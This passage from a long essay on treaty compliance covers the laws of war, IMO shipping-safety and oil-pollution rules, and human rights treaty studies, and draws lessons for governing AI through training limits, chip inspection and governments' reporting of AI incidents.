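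Death counts also depend heavily on a few huge campaigns of bombing, blockade and siege, which the 1949 conventions did little to restrict. An air force could obey every article and still kill tens of thousands of people. *Restraint or Propellant?*, a study of wars from 1900 to 2003, found democracies significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants. This and Morrow's finding that democracies keep the treaties they ratify can both be true if much of the killing broke no treaty those democracies had ratified.

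Neither project can prove that a treaty caused good conduct. Morrow treats ratification by a democracy as a signal that it already intends to comply, so ratification may do more to show which states are already careful than to change how the others behave. His evidence best supports the modest claim that shared rules help two enemies restrain each other when each can hurt the other in the same way. The result on civilians is harder to dismiss because it held up under so many checks. It suggests that joining a treaty does not stop a government that expects to gain from killing them.

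### Which rules armies keep best

Morrow's ranking runs, from best kept to worst:

1. Chemical and biological weapons
2. Ceasefires
3. Conduct at sea
4. Aerial bombing
5. Cultural property
6. The wounded
7. Prisoners of war
8. Civilians

He explains the order by how easily individuals can break each rule. A soldier cannot launch a gas attack unless commanders issue the gas, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. The enemy often cannot tell whether such a killing was ordered, so it may retaliate against a government that was trying to comply, and both sides can then stop showing restraint.

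Discipline only partly explains compliance, because the worst violations were usually state policy. Nearly three fifths of cases fell into the two lowest levels of compliance when the state had ordered the violations, compared with about a third when individuals were responsible.

The top ranking of chemical weapons should also be read with some caution. Morrow and Jo assumed that every state could have made such weapons, and they recorded full compliance wherever specialist histories reported no use. They therefore counted many small states as fully compliant even though those states had no gas to use.

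For AI, the ranking favours rules that only a few leaders can break. A very large training run needs a data centre and a decision by a firm's leaders, so a rival government could reasonably treat a breach of a training limit as deliberate. Thousands of people could misuse a finished model without orders from anyone, so governments would find it much harder to judge one another's good faith. A training limit would make a rival's intentions easier to read, but it would still fail if a government thought breaking it was worth the consequences.

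### The ICRC's warnings and the campaign of 2024 to 2026

Both statistical projects cover only wars between states, but Mantilla points out that internal conflicts have long been the most common kind. For current wars, the main evidence is what the ICRC and other organisations observe in the field. In December 2025, the ICRC's *From New York to Beijing* described respect for the law as "in crisis". The ICRC's *The operational and humanitarian consequences of disregard for the rules of war* reports that 31 Red Cross and Red Crescent staff and volunteers died in attacks that year, and cites a United Nations count of 1,010 humanitarian workers killed in three years.

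These figures show serious harm but, like the ICRC's count of conflicts, they do not measure compliance. It is more revealing that governments invoke exceptions in the law to justify repeated attacks on medical staff and civilian infrastructure, as the ICRC's *Respect for IHL supports fundamental human rights in the most extreme circumstances* reports. Britain and France used the vague scope of Common Article 3 in much the same way in the 1950s. Governments that argue over exceptions still accept that the rules exist, but each time they stretch an exception, they make the next attack easier to defend.

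In September 2024 the ICRC and six states (Brazil, China, France, Jordan, Kazakhstan and South Africa) launched a campaign to strengthen political support for the existing law, without proposing a new treaty. The ICRC's *World leaders united in defence of international humanitarian law* reports that 89 states had joined a year later, and its *Egypt*, a release about a 2026 meeting in Cairo, gives the number as 111. Groups of states led talks on seven themes, including naval warfare.

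The talks produced practical steps, which the ICRC published on 3 November in *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026). The founders also called governments to a conference in Jordan on 7 December, according to the ICRC's *Joint statement on the Global Initiative to galvanize political commitment* (2026). Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only China and France are among the founders. The steps are guidance, so a government can endorse them all without taking on a new legal duty or letting anyone inspect its conduct.

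## 1958 to 1983: why shipping rules stalled and what freed them

In March 1948, seventeen months before states finished the Geneva Conventions, governments signed a treaty in Geneva to create a permanent agency for shipping. The treaty did not enter into force until 17 March 1958. In its first years, the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO, renamed the IMO in 1982) had similar trouble getting governments to accept its safety and pollution rules.

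### An agency that took ten years to open

To take effect, the founding treaty needed 21 parties, including seven with merchant fleets of at least one million gross tons each. The tonnage condition prevented small states from setting up an agency that the shipping powers would ignore, but it also let the shipping powers delay the agency by not joining.

Several governments had a reason to delay joining. Besides safety, the treaty's aims included ending discrimination by governments against foreign ships and examining unfair practices by shipping companies. Shipping lines fixed prices in cartels called liner conferences, and owners in Norway, Denmark, Sweden and Greece earned much of their income by carrying other countries' goods. The owners feared that countries that mostly hired ships would use the agency to regulate prices and routes. All four governments joined only after the treaty entered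 into force, and Norway warned that it might withdraw if the agency took up purely commercial matters.

The drafters had tried to reassure such governments with Article 2, which limited the agency to consultation and advice. The amendments deleting that article did not take effect until November 1984, as a British treaty paper from the FCDO (1986) records.

The Chicago Convention, which left out routes and fares, entered into force 28 months after its conference, while the shipping treaty, which had commercial aims, took ten years. This is some evidence that separating safety from commerce helped aviation, but the comparison is imperfect because shipping could manage without an agency for a while. Britain already looked after the treaty on safety at sea that had grown out of the *Titanic* disaster.

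### Liberia, Panama and the meaning of "largest"

The agency's Assembly, in which every member has a vote, first met in January 1959. It had to elect the 14 members of the Maritime Safety Committee, which prepares the technical rules. The founding treaty required at least eight of them to be "the largest ship-owning nations". Liberia ranked third and Panama eighth among members by registered tonnage, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders*. Instead of either, the Assembly elected France and West Germany, which had smaller fleets.

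Most ships registered in Liberia and Panama belonged to Americans, Greeks and other foreigners, who chose those flags to save on taxes and wages. European shipping nations resented this competition and argued that neither country really owned a fleet. Liberia proposed asking the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which carries legal authority but does not bind states.

In its *Advisory Opinion of 8 June 1960*, the court decided by nine votes to five that the Assembly had broken the treaty. The majority reasoned that the eight seats were meant to guarantee the largest fleets a dominant place on the committee, and that letting the Assembly choose freely would defeat this guarantee. The court therefore needed an objective test, and it chose registered gross tonnage. Judge Moreno Quintana dissented, arguing that ownership mattered more than registration and that a ship's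 owner should have a genuine link with its flag. The Assembly accepted the opinion and elected a new committee.

The ruling brought in two governments whose consent the agency needed, since a safety rule that Liberia ignored would not have covered one of the world's biggest fleets. But it tied influence to a number that shipowners can change by moving their ships to another register. An AI agency that reserved seats for the leading AI countries would likewise have to choose how to measure which countries lead. A data centre in the Gulf owned by an American firm could count towards the host country or the United States, and the treaty would have to specify which.

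### How silence blocked the safety rules

Governments adopted a new version of SOLAS, the treaty on safety at sea, on 17 June 1960, and it entered into force on 26 May 1965, according to i-law. That November the cruise ship *Yarmouth Castle* burned on its way from Miami to the Bahamas, and 90 people died. The agency adopted stricter fire rules for passenger ships within about a year. Between 1966 and 1973 it adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 treaty, but none took effect.

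Each amendment needed the express acceptance of two thirds of the parties. IMO explains that this was often more than the number of acceptances the treaty itself had needed to enter into force. The 1960 treaty had required only 15, but with 90 parties, an amendment to it would need 60. The treaty therefore became harder to amend as more countries joined.

Few governments opposed the fire rules, but most had no urgent reason to take a technical text through their parliaments or ministries. Under this procedure, doing nothing had the same effect as voting no. In 1966, without waiting for other governments, the US Congress passed a law applying the new fire standards to foreign passenger ships that picked up Americans at US ports.

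The agency responded by writing a new treaty, SOLAS 1974. It included the amendments that governments had already agreed on and added tacit acceptance for most later changes, as UN Atlas of the Oceans' *SOLAS Convention* describes. Governments still had to ratify the new treaty one by one under the old rules, so it did not enter into force until 25 May 1980.

Article VIII of SOLAS 1974 sets out the procedure for technical amendments:

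1. The Maritime Safety Committee, enlarged to include every party to the treaty, adopts the amendment by two thirds of the parties present and voting.
2. Governments then have two years to object. The same majority can choose another period, but not one shorter than a year.
3. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object. It also fails if the objectors' merchant fleets together make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage.
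4. Otherwise it enters into force six months after the period ends, for every party except those that objected.

Suppose a treaty has 90 parties and the committee adopts a rule requiring cargo ships to carry a second fire pump. Of the 90 governments, 48 want the rule, 12 oppose it and 30 never reply. The 12 opponents have 20% of world tonnage, and the committee has chosen the shortest period for objections.

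| | Express acceptance, as in 1960 | Tacit acceptance, as in 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the matter | At least 60 governments must accept | The rule fails if 31 governments object, or if objectors have half of world tonnage |
| 48 supporters | Each must send an acceptance | They need do nothing |
| 30 that never reply | They count against the rule | They count in favour |
| 12 opponents | They need do nothing | Each must object within a year |
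| Result | 12 acceptances short, so no rule | In force after 18 months for 78 states |

The governments want the same things in both columns. If ten more countries joined the treaty and also failed to reply, the old procedure would require 67 acceptances and the rule would be 19 short.

Governments with large fleets can still block a rule under the new procedure. If four of the 12 opponents ran the biggest registers and together had 52% of world tonnage, those four could stop the rule even though 78 governments had not objected.

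A government has less room to change its mind in shipping than in aviation, where it can still file a difference later. Under SOLAS, a government that misses the deadline to object to an amendment has to apply it, although it can give notice before the amendment takes effect that it needs up to a year longer.

The procedure has worked quickly. Amendments the committee adopted in June 2015 took effect on 1 January 2017, close to the 18-month minimum. But amendments to the IMO's founding treaty still need express acceptance by two thirds of the members. One set from November 1993 took effect nine years later, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, and i-law lists another from December 2021 as not yet in force. The second set would enlarge the IMO's Council and has been delayed, as ICAO's extra Council seats have been.

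Tacit acceptance prevents delays caused by governments' inattention, but it cannot make governments agree. Two thirds of the voting governments must still adopt an amendment first, and the IMO's later deadlock over a carbon price arose before adoption. An AI agency could use the procedure to speed up changes to test methods, but not to get a leading AI country to agree to a limit on training.

### Why tankers put oil in the sea

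A tanker that has delivered its cargo is too light to sail safely, so it takes on sea water as ballast. For decades crews pumped this water into the empty cargo tanks and washed other tanks with it. The practice began when tankers mostly carried refined oils that evaporated quickly and were not considered pollutants, according to the National Research Council's *Tanker Spills* (1991). After the Second World War, tankers carried much more crude oil, which can float for long distances and wash up on beaches.

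About 0.4% of a crude cargo sticks to the tanks. In *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (1995), the political scientist Ronald Mitchell calculates that this came to 400 tons on an average voyage. Captains pumped the oily water from the tanks overboard before they reached the loading port, because this was cheapest. Tankers discharged at least a million tons of oil a year.

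Routine discharges put more oil into the sea than shipwrecks did, but estimates of the ratio differ. Mitchell puts it at two to one. *Toward Compatible International and Domestic Regimes of Civil Liability for Oil Pollution* (2011) gives figures from the 1970s that imply about five to one, with 25.4% of the oil entering the world's waters coming from ordinary tanker operations and 4.8% from accidents. The estimates may differ partly because accidents vary greatly from year to year.

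Britain had many oiled beaches and seabirds, and it called the conference that produced the first oil pollution treaty in 1954. The treaty barred tankers from discharging oily mixtures within 50 miles of most coasts, so captains could comply by discharging farther out. It entered into force in July 1958. Governments tightened it in 1962 and again in October 1969, but the 1969 changes took effect only in January 1978, according to the notes to the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution of the Sea by Oil* (1954).

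### From the *Torrey Canyon* to MARPOL

On 18 March 1967 the Liberian-flagged supertanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off south-west England with more than 100,000 tons of crude oil. The British air force bombed the wreck to burn the oil, but the spill still polluted long stretches of the English and French coasts. Lawyers were unsure whether a government could legally destroy a foreign ship outside its own waters. In 1969 states agreed on a treaty that allows a threatened coastal state to act in such cases, and on another that makes shipowners liable for oil damage.

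The disaster also gave governments a reason to replace the 1954 treaty. They adopted the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, known as MARPOL, on 2 November 1973. It required large new tankers to have segregated ballast tanks, which hold only water, so that ballast never mixes with oil. But it could enter into force only after 15 states with half the world's tonnage had ratified it, and by 1976 only Jordan, Kenya and Tunisia had done so. One obstacle was that states also had to accept rules on chemical cargoes that many did not yet know how to carry out.

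A run of tanker accidents in the winter of 1976 to 1977, several of them in or near American waters, led to a second conference, which adopted a protocol on 17 February 1978 (Centre for International Law, *1978 Protocol Relating to the 1973 International Convention*, 1978). MARPOL was not yet in force, so the protocol absorbed it (ICS Class, *Module 2H Oil Pollution Prevention*, a course for ship surveyors, 2022). States could now join both at once and put off the rules on chemicals. The combined treaty entered into force on 2 October 1983 and replaced the 1954 treaty between its parties (copy published by Slov-Lex, 2025).

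The protocol extended the equipment rules to more ships and added crude oil washing, in which the crew cleans the tanks with jets of the crude oil cargo while unloading. The oil dissolves the sludge that water leaves behind, and the crew can pump most of that sludge ashore with the cargo. *Crude Oil Washing Implementation and Operating Procedures*, by BP employees Barker and Allsop, notes that the conference accepted this method as an alternative to segregated ballast on existing tankers, which let those ships keep their full cargo capacity.

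Under the resulting schedule, large tankers built before 1980 needed either segregated ballast or crude oil washing. Those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated ballast, and later ones needed both.

### The cheap rule that captains broke and the costly one that owners obeyed

MARPOL also kept three limits on discharges, which oil companies had helped design. Near coasts, a tanker could release only ballast clean enough to leave no visible trace. Farther out, it could release up to 60 litres of oil per mile. Over a whole ballast voyage, it could release no more oil than one part in 15,000 of its cargo capacity. For a tanker that carried 100,000 tons, that was less than 7 tons, compared with the 400 tons that might stick to its tanks. Full compliance would therefore have ended nearly all of this pollution without any new tanks.

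The treaty tried to solve one problem with two kinds of rule. Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, used this as a natural experiment. Both rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and owners had strong financial reasons to break either, so any difference in compliance had to come from the rules themselves.

From 1954 to 1978, when discharge limits were the main tool, tankers released between three and thirty times the legal amount, according to Mitchell's figures as cited by Downs and colleagues. Mitchell found that compliance with the equipment rules, by contrast, was "almost perfect".

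On cost alone, one would have expected the opposite result. Segregated ballast added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, and it left less room for cargo. The discharge limits required only careful handling of the oil, which could save $17,000 a voyage. But much of that saving went to the company that owned the cargo, while an independent tanker owner bore the extra work and delay. This helps explain why oil companies supported the limits and captains ignored them.

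The two kinds of rule also differed in who could detect a violation and who could punish it:

| Rule | Who could detect a violation | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Only clean ballast near coasts | Coastal patrols by aircraft and ships | Courts of the country that detected it |
| At most 60 litres per mile farther out | Patrols, which rarely covered the open ocean | Courts of the flag state |
| At most 1/15,000 of capacity per voyage | Inspectors in oil-exporting ports | Courts of the exporting or flag state |
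| Segregated ballast or crude oil washing | Inspectors in any port, and the builders | Courts, and any port, by detaining the ship |

A captain could empty his tanks at night, hundreds of miles from land, and nobody could easily prove which ship had left the slick. The limit on total discharges was easier to check, because a tanker that arrived to load with perfectly clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its oil. But only exporting countries could make that check, and they had little reason to, because the oil was mostly on other countries' beaches and a strict port might lose customers to a lax one.

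An inspector in any port could see whether a tanker had separate ballast tanks. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, new ships also had to carry a certificate of compliance from October 1983, and existing ships from a year later. A port could detain a ship without one, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine for a discharge. After 250 days, the detention would have cost as much as the required equipment.

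Most owners never tried to get an illegal tanker past the inspectors. To build one, an owner needed a shipyard to leave out the required tanks, a surveyor to certify the ship anyway and an insurer to cover it. Mitchell concludes that the equipment rules worked partly because they prevented violations, whereas the discharge limits could only deter them. Governments also saved money by relying on surveys that ships already underwent.

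Downs and colleagues cite the case to dispute the view that treaties need little enforcement. They point out that openness about tankers' equipment would have achieved little if ports had been unable to detain the ships. Mitchell includes credible penalties among his own explanations, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

A crew with tanks that met the rules could still dump the oily water from washing them, so good equipment did not guarantee clean seas. Oil prices also rose steeply in the 1970s, which gave owners a reason to keep more oil on board even without a treaty. But higher prices gave owners no reason to spend $5 million on ballast tanks, so prices cannot explain why the equipment rules did so well.

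For AI, Mitchell's result favours requirements that an inspector can check on a physical object before anyone uses it, such as metering equipment on the chips in a data centre. A promise not to train a certain kind of model is closer to a discharge limit, because outsiders may not be able to tell what a data centre is computing. As with aircraft, governments would also need a point of control, something as effective as a port ban, to stop a non-compliant data centre from doing business.

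### Treaty design or American pressure

Another explanation for the success of the equipment rules is a change of leadership. Some of the best evidence for it also comes from Mitchell, in an earlier paper, *Intentional Oil Pollution* (1993). Britain had pushed for the early rules with moderate commitment and limited power over other countries. The United States, which took over the lead in the 1970s, wanted much stronger protection, had far more influence and could draw on more than 15 years of failed policies.

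The Americans proposed double hulls, which were even more expensive than segregated ballast. Most shipping states disliked the ballast rule, but Mitchell writes that they accepted it largely to avoid the American proposal. They also had reason to think the United States would act alone, as it had over fire safety in 1966. In October 1978 Congress put segregated ballast and crude oil washing into American law. In February 1981, the U.S. Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 1-81* gave inspectors instructions for enforcing that law, more than two and a half years before MARPOL was in force.

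An owner who hoped to sell oil to the world's largest importer therefore needed the equipment anyway. By Downs and colleagues' measure, this makes MARPOL shallower than it looks, because many tankers would have had the tanks or washing systems without it, though it is impossible to say how many. Without the treaty, tankers that never visited American ports could have avoided the cost. MARPOL gave other ports a common rule and the right to detain those tankers too.

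American pressure convincingly explains why states adopted the equipment rules in 1978. It does not explain why owners obeyed those rules while captains broke the discharge limits, since the United States supported both. The United States could enforce an equipment rule by closing its ports to ships without the right tanks. It had no similar way to punish a captain who cleaned his tanks in the middle of the Atlantic, because American port officials could not tell what he had done there, and only the flag state could prosecute him.

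## 1966 onward: human rights treaties and their measured effects

From 1983 a port could detain a tanker that lacked the required tanks, but no foreign official has similar power over a government that tortures its own prisoners. Hathaway (2002) pointed out in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* that other governments also have little reason to act, because the abuse does not directly harm them. Human rights treaties are therefore a hard test of whether a written promise can change what a government does at home.

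### Why one covenant became two

In 1950 the General Assembly decided that the binding covenant it had put off in 1948 should cover all the rights in the Universal Declaration. Western governments objected, and in February 1952 they won a vote to split the covenant in two. They argued that a court can order a government to release a prisoner, but cannot usefully order a poor country to build hospitals it cannot afford. The Soviet Union and many developing countries replied that the two kinds of rights depended on each other.

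The two treaties' obligations differ accordingly. A party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights must respect and ensure rights such as fair trial and freedom from torture. A party to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights must take steps toward the rights it lists "to the maximum of its available resources", so a violation is much harder to prove.

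The commission finished both drafts in 1954, but the Assembly's Third Committee spent 12 years reviewing them. The United States had announced in 1953 that it would not join. During those years, the UN's membership doubled as colonies became independent. Both covenants open with the right of peoples to self-determination, which mattered greatly to the new members.

On 16 December 1966 the UN General Assembly adopted the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights by 105 votes to 0 and the covenant on civil and political rights by 106 to 0. An optional protocol that lets individuals complain to a committee about violations of the second covenant had less support, passing by 66 votes to 2 with 38 abstentions.

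Each covenant needed 35 ratifications, and both entered into force in early 1976, more than 27 years after the Declaration. By 2001 the economic covenant had 144 parties and the civil and political covenant had 147, according to *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005).

### Reports, complaints and courts

Each covenant has a committee of 18 independent experts. Every few years, a government sends the committee a report on its laws and practice, and campaign groups send their own accounts, which often contradict the government's. The experts then question the government's delegation in public and publish their conclusions. Separate treaties on racial discrimination, women's rights, torture and children's rights work in much the same way. None of these committees can compel a government to do anything.

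A person whose government has accepted the complaint procedure can also complain to the committee, usually after trying the courts at home. The committee studies the written arguments, decides whether the government broke the treaty and, if so, recommends a remedy. Governments often ignore these decisions, which carry no penalty.

Governments with bad records still try to avoid such procedures. Under Article 21 of the 1984 Convention against Torture, one state can complain about another if both have accepted the article. Among countries that scored at least 6 out of 10 for democracy, Hathaway found that those with the worst torture ratings had ratified the convention about as often as those with the best (51% and 49%). But only 2% of the worst had accepted Article 21, compared with 42% of the best. States have hardly ever made such complaints, so even a remote chance of scrutiny seems to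 have deterred governments more than the ban on torture did.

Regional courts have more power. The European Court of Human Rights opened in 1959 and is part of the Council of Europe, which later drafted the first AI treaty. Individuals can sue their governments there, and its judgments are binding. Governments usually pay the compensation it awards, but are slower to change the law or police practice that led to the case. The Americas and Africa also have human rights courts, though fewer governments there let individuals bring cases directly. Asia has no regional human rights court.

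### How the United States and China limit their exposure

The United States ratified the civil and political covenant in 1992, 15 years after signing it. One of its reservations kept its right to execute people for crimes committed before the age of 18, which the covenant forbids. Several European governments objected. The Supreme Court ended such executions in 2005, but based its ruling on the US Constitution.

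The Senate also declared that the covenant's main articles would not take effect in American courts without further legislation. A prisoner therefore cannot win a case simply by showing that a state broke the covenant. Kuhner (2003) found that the United States had ratified three of the seven major human rights treaties, all with conditions that prevented direct enforcement in American courts.

China signed the civil and political covenant in October 1998 but has never ratified it, so it does not have to guarantee the covenant's rights in mainland China or report to the committee on them. The covenant does apply in Hong Kong, because Britain extended it to the territory before the 1997 handover. When China ratified the economic covenant in 2001, it stated that it would apply the right to form trade unions in line with its own law, which allows only one national union federation.

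Both governments have thus supported human rights treaties without letting anyone enforce the civil and political covenant against them at home. Most frontier AI developers work in these two countries. If an AI treaty allowed similar reservations, both governments could sign it without giving any court or inspector power over those developers.

### The first large studies

Hathaway compiled data on 166 countries over nearly 40 years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's seats in parliament. Countries that had ratified human rights treaties generally had better ratings than those that had not, but the treaties may not be the cause, since a peaceful, democratic country may both ratify more readily and treat people better for other reasons.

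She therefore controlled for democracy, income, war, population and other influences, and for each country's rating in the previous year. Most of her tests also allowed for lasting differences between countries. She then tested whether ratings were better or worse than expected as the number of years since ratification increased. For most of the measures she used ordered probit, a statistical method for outcomes on a ranked scale.

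She found no treaty that was reliably associated with better practice, and most of the UN treaties showed no clear effect in either direction. Most of the clear results were associations with worse practice. For example, parties to the Genocide Convention had worse genocide ratings than she would otherwise have expected. This result disappeared when she dropped the controls for individual countries, while the Torture Convention looked harmful only when she dropped them. Because these findings depend so much on the method, they are weak evidence that the treaties did harm, and they are no evidence that the treaties helped.

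Full democracies did somewhat better. Those that ratified had better ratings than expected for genocide, women's seats and one measure of civil liberties, but worse ratings than expected for torture. Most of the good results disappeared when she included less complete democracies.

Hathaway suggested that governments win credit for ratifying whether or not they change anything. If nobody checks what a government does afterward, it can ratify to escape pressure for difficult reforms. She warned that her figures did not prove this, because governments with worse records might be more inclined to ratify, and monitors might know more about abuses in countries that had ratified.

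The legal scholars Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks replied in *Measuring the Effects of Human Rights Treaties* (2003), which questioned what the existing figures measured but offered no new dataset. A government that begins to comply may let visitors into its prisons, who will then report abuses that nobody had recorded before. The date of ratification is also a poor guide to when a treaty starts to have an effect, because a government may change its laws before it ratifies or many years afterwards.

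Hathaway had anticipated the point about reporting. She found that the US State Department's annual human rights reports, one of her main sources, tended to be less critical of a country just after it ratified. That is a fair answer for the first few years, but scrutiny could still have increased later.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui then studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They rated each state every year on a five-point scale of political imprisonment, torture, killing and disappearances, and again used ordered probit. States that had ratified more of six core treaties were more repressive than expected. Five of the treaties also showed this pattern individually, while the one on racial discrimination showed no clear effect.

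States whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations were less repressive. In the basic model, a state's citizens would have needed to belong to roughly 230 more of these organisations to offset the repression associated with one more treaty. Citizens of the average state belonged to 495.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui called this the "paradox of empty promises". Governments ratify for show, but campaigners can then hold them to what they signed. The study's evidence about campaigners is weaker than it seems, because its count covers international organisations in general, not just human rights groups, and a government that is already easing repression will probably let its citizens join more of them.

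### How better monitoring can hide an improvement

These studies faced two statistical problems. One was selection, which arises because governments choose whether to ratify. Suppose a military ruler falls and an elected government ratifies the Torture Convention. That government might have reduced torture anyway, so a simple comparison would overstate the treaty's benefit. If a dictator ratifies to please aid donors while planning a crackdown, the treaty will wrongly appear to have caused the abuses.

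The other problem is that monitors count only the abuses they find. Imagine two countries where the police torture 1,000 people a year. One ratifies the convention and cuts the number to 700. It also admits prison visitors, so monitors now find 40% of cases instead of 20%. In the other country nothing changes except that monitors become slightly better at their work:

| | Actual cases, before and after | Share that monitors find | Recorded cases, before and after |
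|---|---|---|---|
| Country that ratifies | 1,000, then 700 | 20%, then 40% | 200, then 280 |
| Country that stays out | 1,000, then 1,000 | 20%, then 25% | 200, then 250 |

Torture fell by 30% in the country that ratified, but recorded torture rose by 40%, compared with 25% in the country that did not ratify. A researcher who saw only the recorded figures would conclude that ratification made torture worse.

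Controlling for the calendar year removes any growth in scrutiny that affects all countries equally, but not the extra scrutiny in countries that ratified. Governments will have the same problem if they agree to share reports of AI incidents, because a country with a good reporting system will appear to have more accidents than one that does not look for them.

### Simmons and the problem of selection

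Hathaway looked for an instrumental variable, which here means a factor that affects whether a country ratifies a treaty but is not otherwise connected to how the country treats people. Such a factor can help separate a treaty's effect from a government's reasons for joining, but she could not find one.

The political scientist Beth Simmons used several in her book *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), including how many other states in the region had ratified and how difficult a country's ratification procedure was. She applied them to data from many countries on civil rights, torture, women's rights and children's rights, and added case studies of countries such as Chile and Israel.

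Simmons found the clearest benefits in countries that were neither stable democracies nor firm dictatorships. People in a stable democracy usually have strong protection, so a treaty adds little. Under a firm dictatorship, people cannot safely organise or expect a judge to rule against the government. People in the countries in between have both a reason to use the treaty and some chance of succeeding.

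In Simmons's account, human rights treaties take effect mainly through people within the country. Ratification puts a subject on the government's agenda, lawyers cite the treaty in court, and campaigners use it to recruit supporters and embarrass officials. Israel, for example, joined the Torture Convention in 1991. Israeli human rights groups and Palestinian detainees took the security service to the country's Supreme Court, which banned several violent methods of interrogation in 1999. But the judges relied mainly on Israeli law, and complaints of torture continued, so the change was incomplete and at most partly due to the treaty.

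Simmons's approach is more convincing than a simple comparison, but her instruments are imperfect. Neighbouring countries often ratify together because the whole region is becoming more democratic, as much of Latin America was in the 1980s, and that change could reduce abuse by itself. Her results also conflict with those of Hathaway, who found little benefit once she looked beyond full democracies. Simmons's finding deserves more weight because she did more to account for selection and explained why the benefits should appear where they did.

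### Fariss and the changing standard

Most of this research, including Simmons's work on torture, depended on annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International, a campaign group. Scores researchers derived from these reports barely changed over 35 years, even though democracy had spread. *Information Effects and Human Rights Data* (Clark and Sikkink, 2013) compared two widely used sets of scores with the reports behind them for Latin American countries and found that better information had affected both the reports and the scores.

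Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argued that monitors had become stricter, looking harder and in more places for abuse and counting more acts as abuse. Amnesty at first concentrated on political prisoners and did not document disappearances in Guatemala until 1976, although government agents had already made many opponents disappear. In 1999, in a case about police beatings in France, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that acts it had once called "inhuman and degrading" might count as torture in future.

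Fariss built a statistical model that estimates each country's true level of repression from several imperfect sources. Unlike older models, it allows the standard behind the annual reports to change, so the same amount of abuse can get different scores in different years. To detect these changes, he compared the reports with records of genocide and other mass killing, which researchers revise as new facts emerge. The model covers 9,267 country-years (one country in one year) from 1949 to 2010. Its estimates show that respect for human rights improved over time and was greater in countries that had ratified the Torture Convention than in those that had not.

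*The Changing Standard of Accountability* (Fariss 2017) extended the test to other UN human rights treaties. Ratification was again associated with greater respect for rights, and the result held across several measures.

Guatemala shows how much the choice of data matters. A truth commission found that the army committed most of its killings between 1981 and 1983. But Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui used Guatemala as an example of empty promises, because it had ratified all six core treaties by 1992 and, in their account, its violations then "reached an extreme" in 1994 and 1995. Fariss compared the State Department's reports on Guatemala for 1981, 1991 and 2001 and found that the section on torture had grown much longer and more specific. A widely used index rated torture there as worse in 2001, five years after the civil war ended, than in 1991.

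One weakness of Fariss's model is that it treats repression as a single quantity and uses mass killing to estimate whether the standards for reporting torture have changed. If governments stopped committing massacres but kept torturing prisoners, the model could show a general improvement when only the method of repression had changed. The evidence that monitors became stricter is strong, but the size of the improvement is less certain.

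Better measurement does not solve the selection problem either. Chilton and Posner (2018) compared research on treaties with an older debate about whether higher incomes make countries democratic. Rich countries are more often democracies, but economists found that this link disappeared once they allowed for lasting differences between countries. Researchers could similarly credit treaties with improvements they did not cause if the countries that ratified were those with a long history of improving rights.

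More recent work examines how treaties might produce change. States that report to the UN committees tend to improve, perhaps because officials have to collect information and campaigners can use the hearing to attract attention. This too could reflect selection, since a government that takes its reports seriously may already want to improve. Researchers have also run experiments that compare the opinions of people who are told that a practice breaks a treaty with those of people who are not. These experiments avoid the selection problem, but a change in survey opinion does not show that police conduct would change.

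Fariss's work has seriously weakened the claim that ratification makes abuse worse. The case that treaties help is strongest for countries where lawyers, judges and campaigners have some freedom to use them. There is little sign that ratification alone protects anyone in a secure dictatorship.

### Money, late reports and withdrawals

The committees depend on governments to send reports, and most governments are late. In the late 2010s, only about a fifth of states had no overdue report. The committees already had a backlog, so they could not have coped if every state had reported on time. In 2025 the UN ran short of cash, largely because member states had not paid their dues in full or on time, and it cancelled or postponed some of the committees' sessions.

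Few states have tried to leave the main treaties. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the civil and political covenant in 1997, but the covenant has no exit clause. The UN said North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed, and it formally remains a party.

Governments have more often left the procedures that let people bring complaints. Jamaica withdrew from the covenant's optional protocol in 1997, and Trinidad and Tobago left in 2000, after disputes over prisoners on death row. Rwanda, Tanzania, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire later withdrew their permission for individuals to take cases directly to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. All six remained bound by the underlying promises.

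The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights that September. The European Court can still rule on what Russia did before then, but the Russian government has refused to carry out the Court's judgments.

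## 1977 to 2026: rules for new weapons, from the Additional Protocols to autonomous weapons

In 1968 a United Nations human rights conference in Tehran called for better protection of people in war. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 had no general rule on bombing cities, and the war in Vietnam made this omission hard to defend. A diplomatic conference opened in Geneva in 1974 and on 8 June 1977 adopted two additions to the conventions: Additional Protocol I, on wars between states, and the much shorter Additional Protocol II, on civil wars.

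### Additional Protocol I and the duty to review new weapons

Article 48 of Protocol I requires armies to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants. Article 51 forbids indiscriminate attacks, such as bombing a whole town because it contains several separate military targets. It also forbids attacks likely to harm civilians more than the military gain can justify. Article 57 requires commanders to take precautions, such as checking that a target is military.

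Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". Military lawyers first look for a treaty that bans the weapon outright. They then ask whether it causes needless suffering or cannot be aimed at a military target, and whether the planned ways of using it would be lawful.

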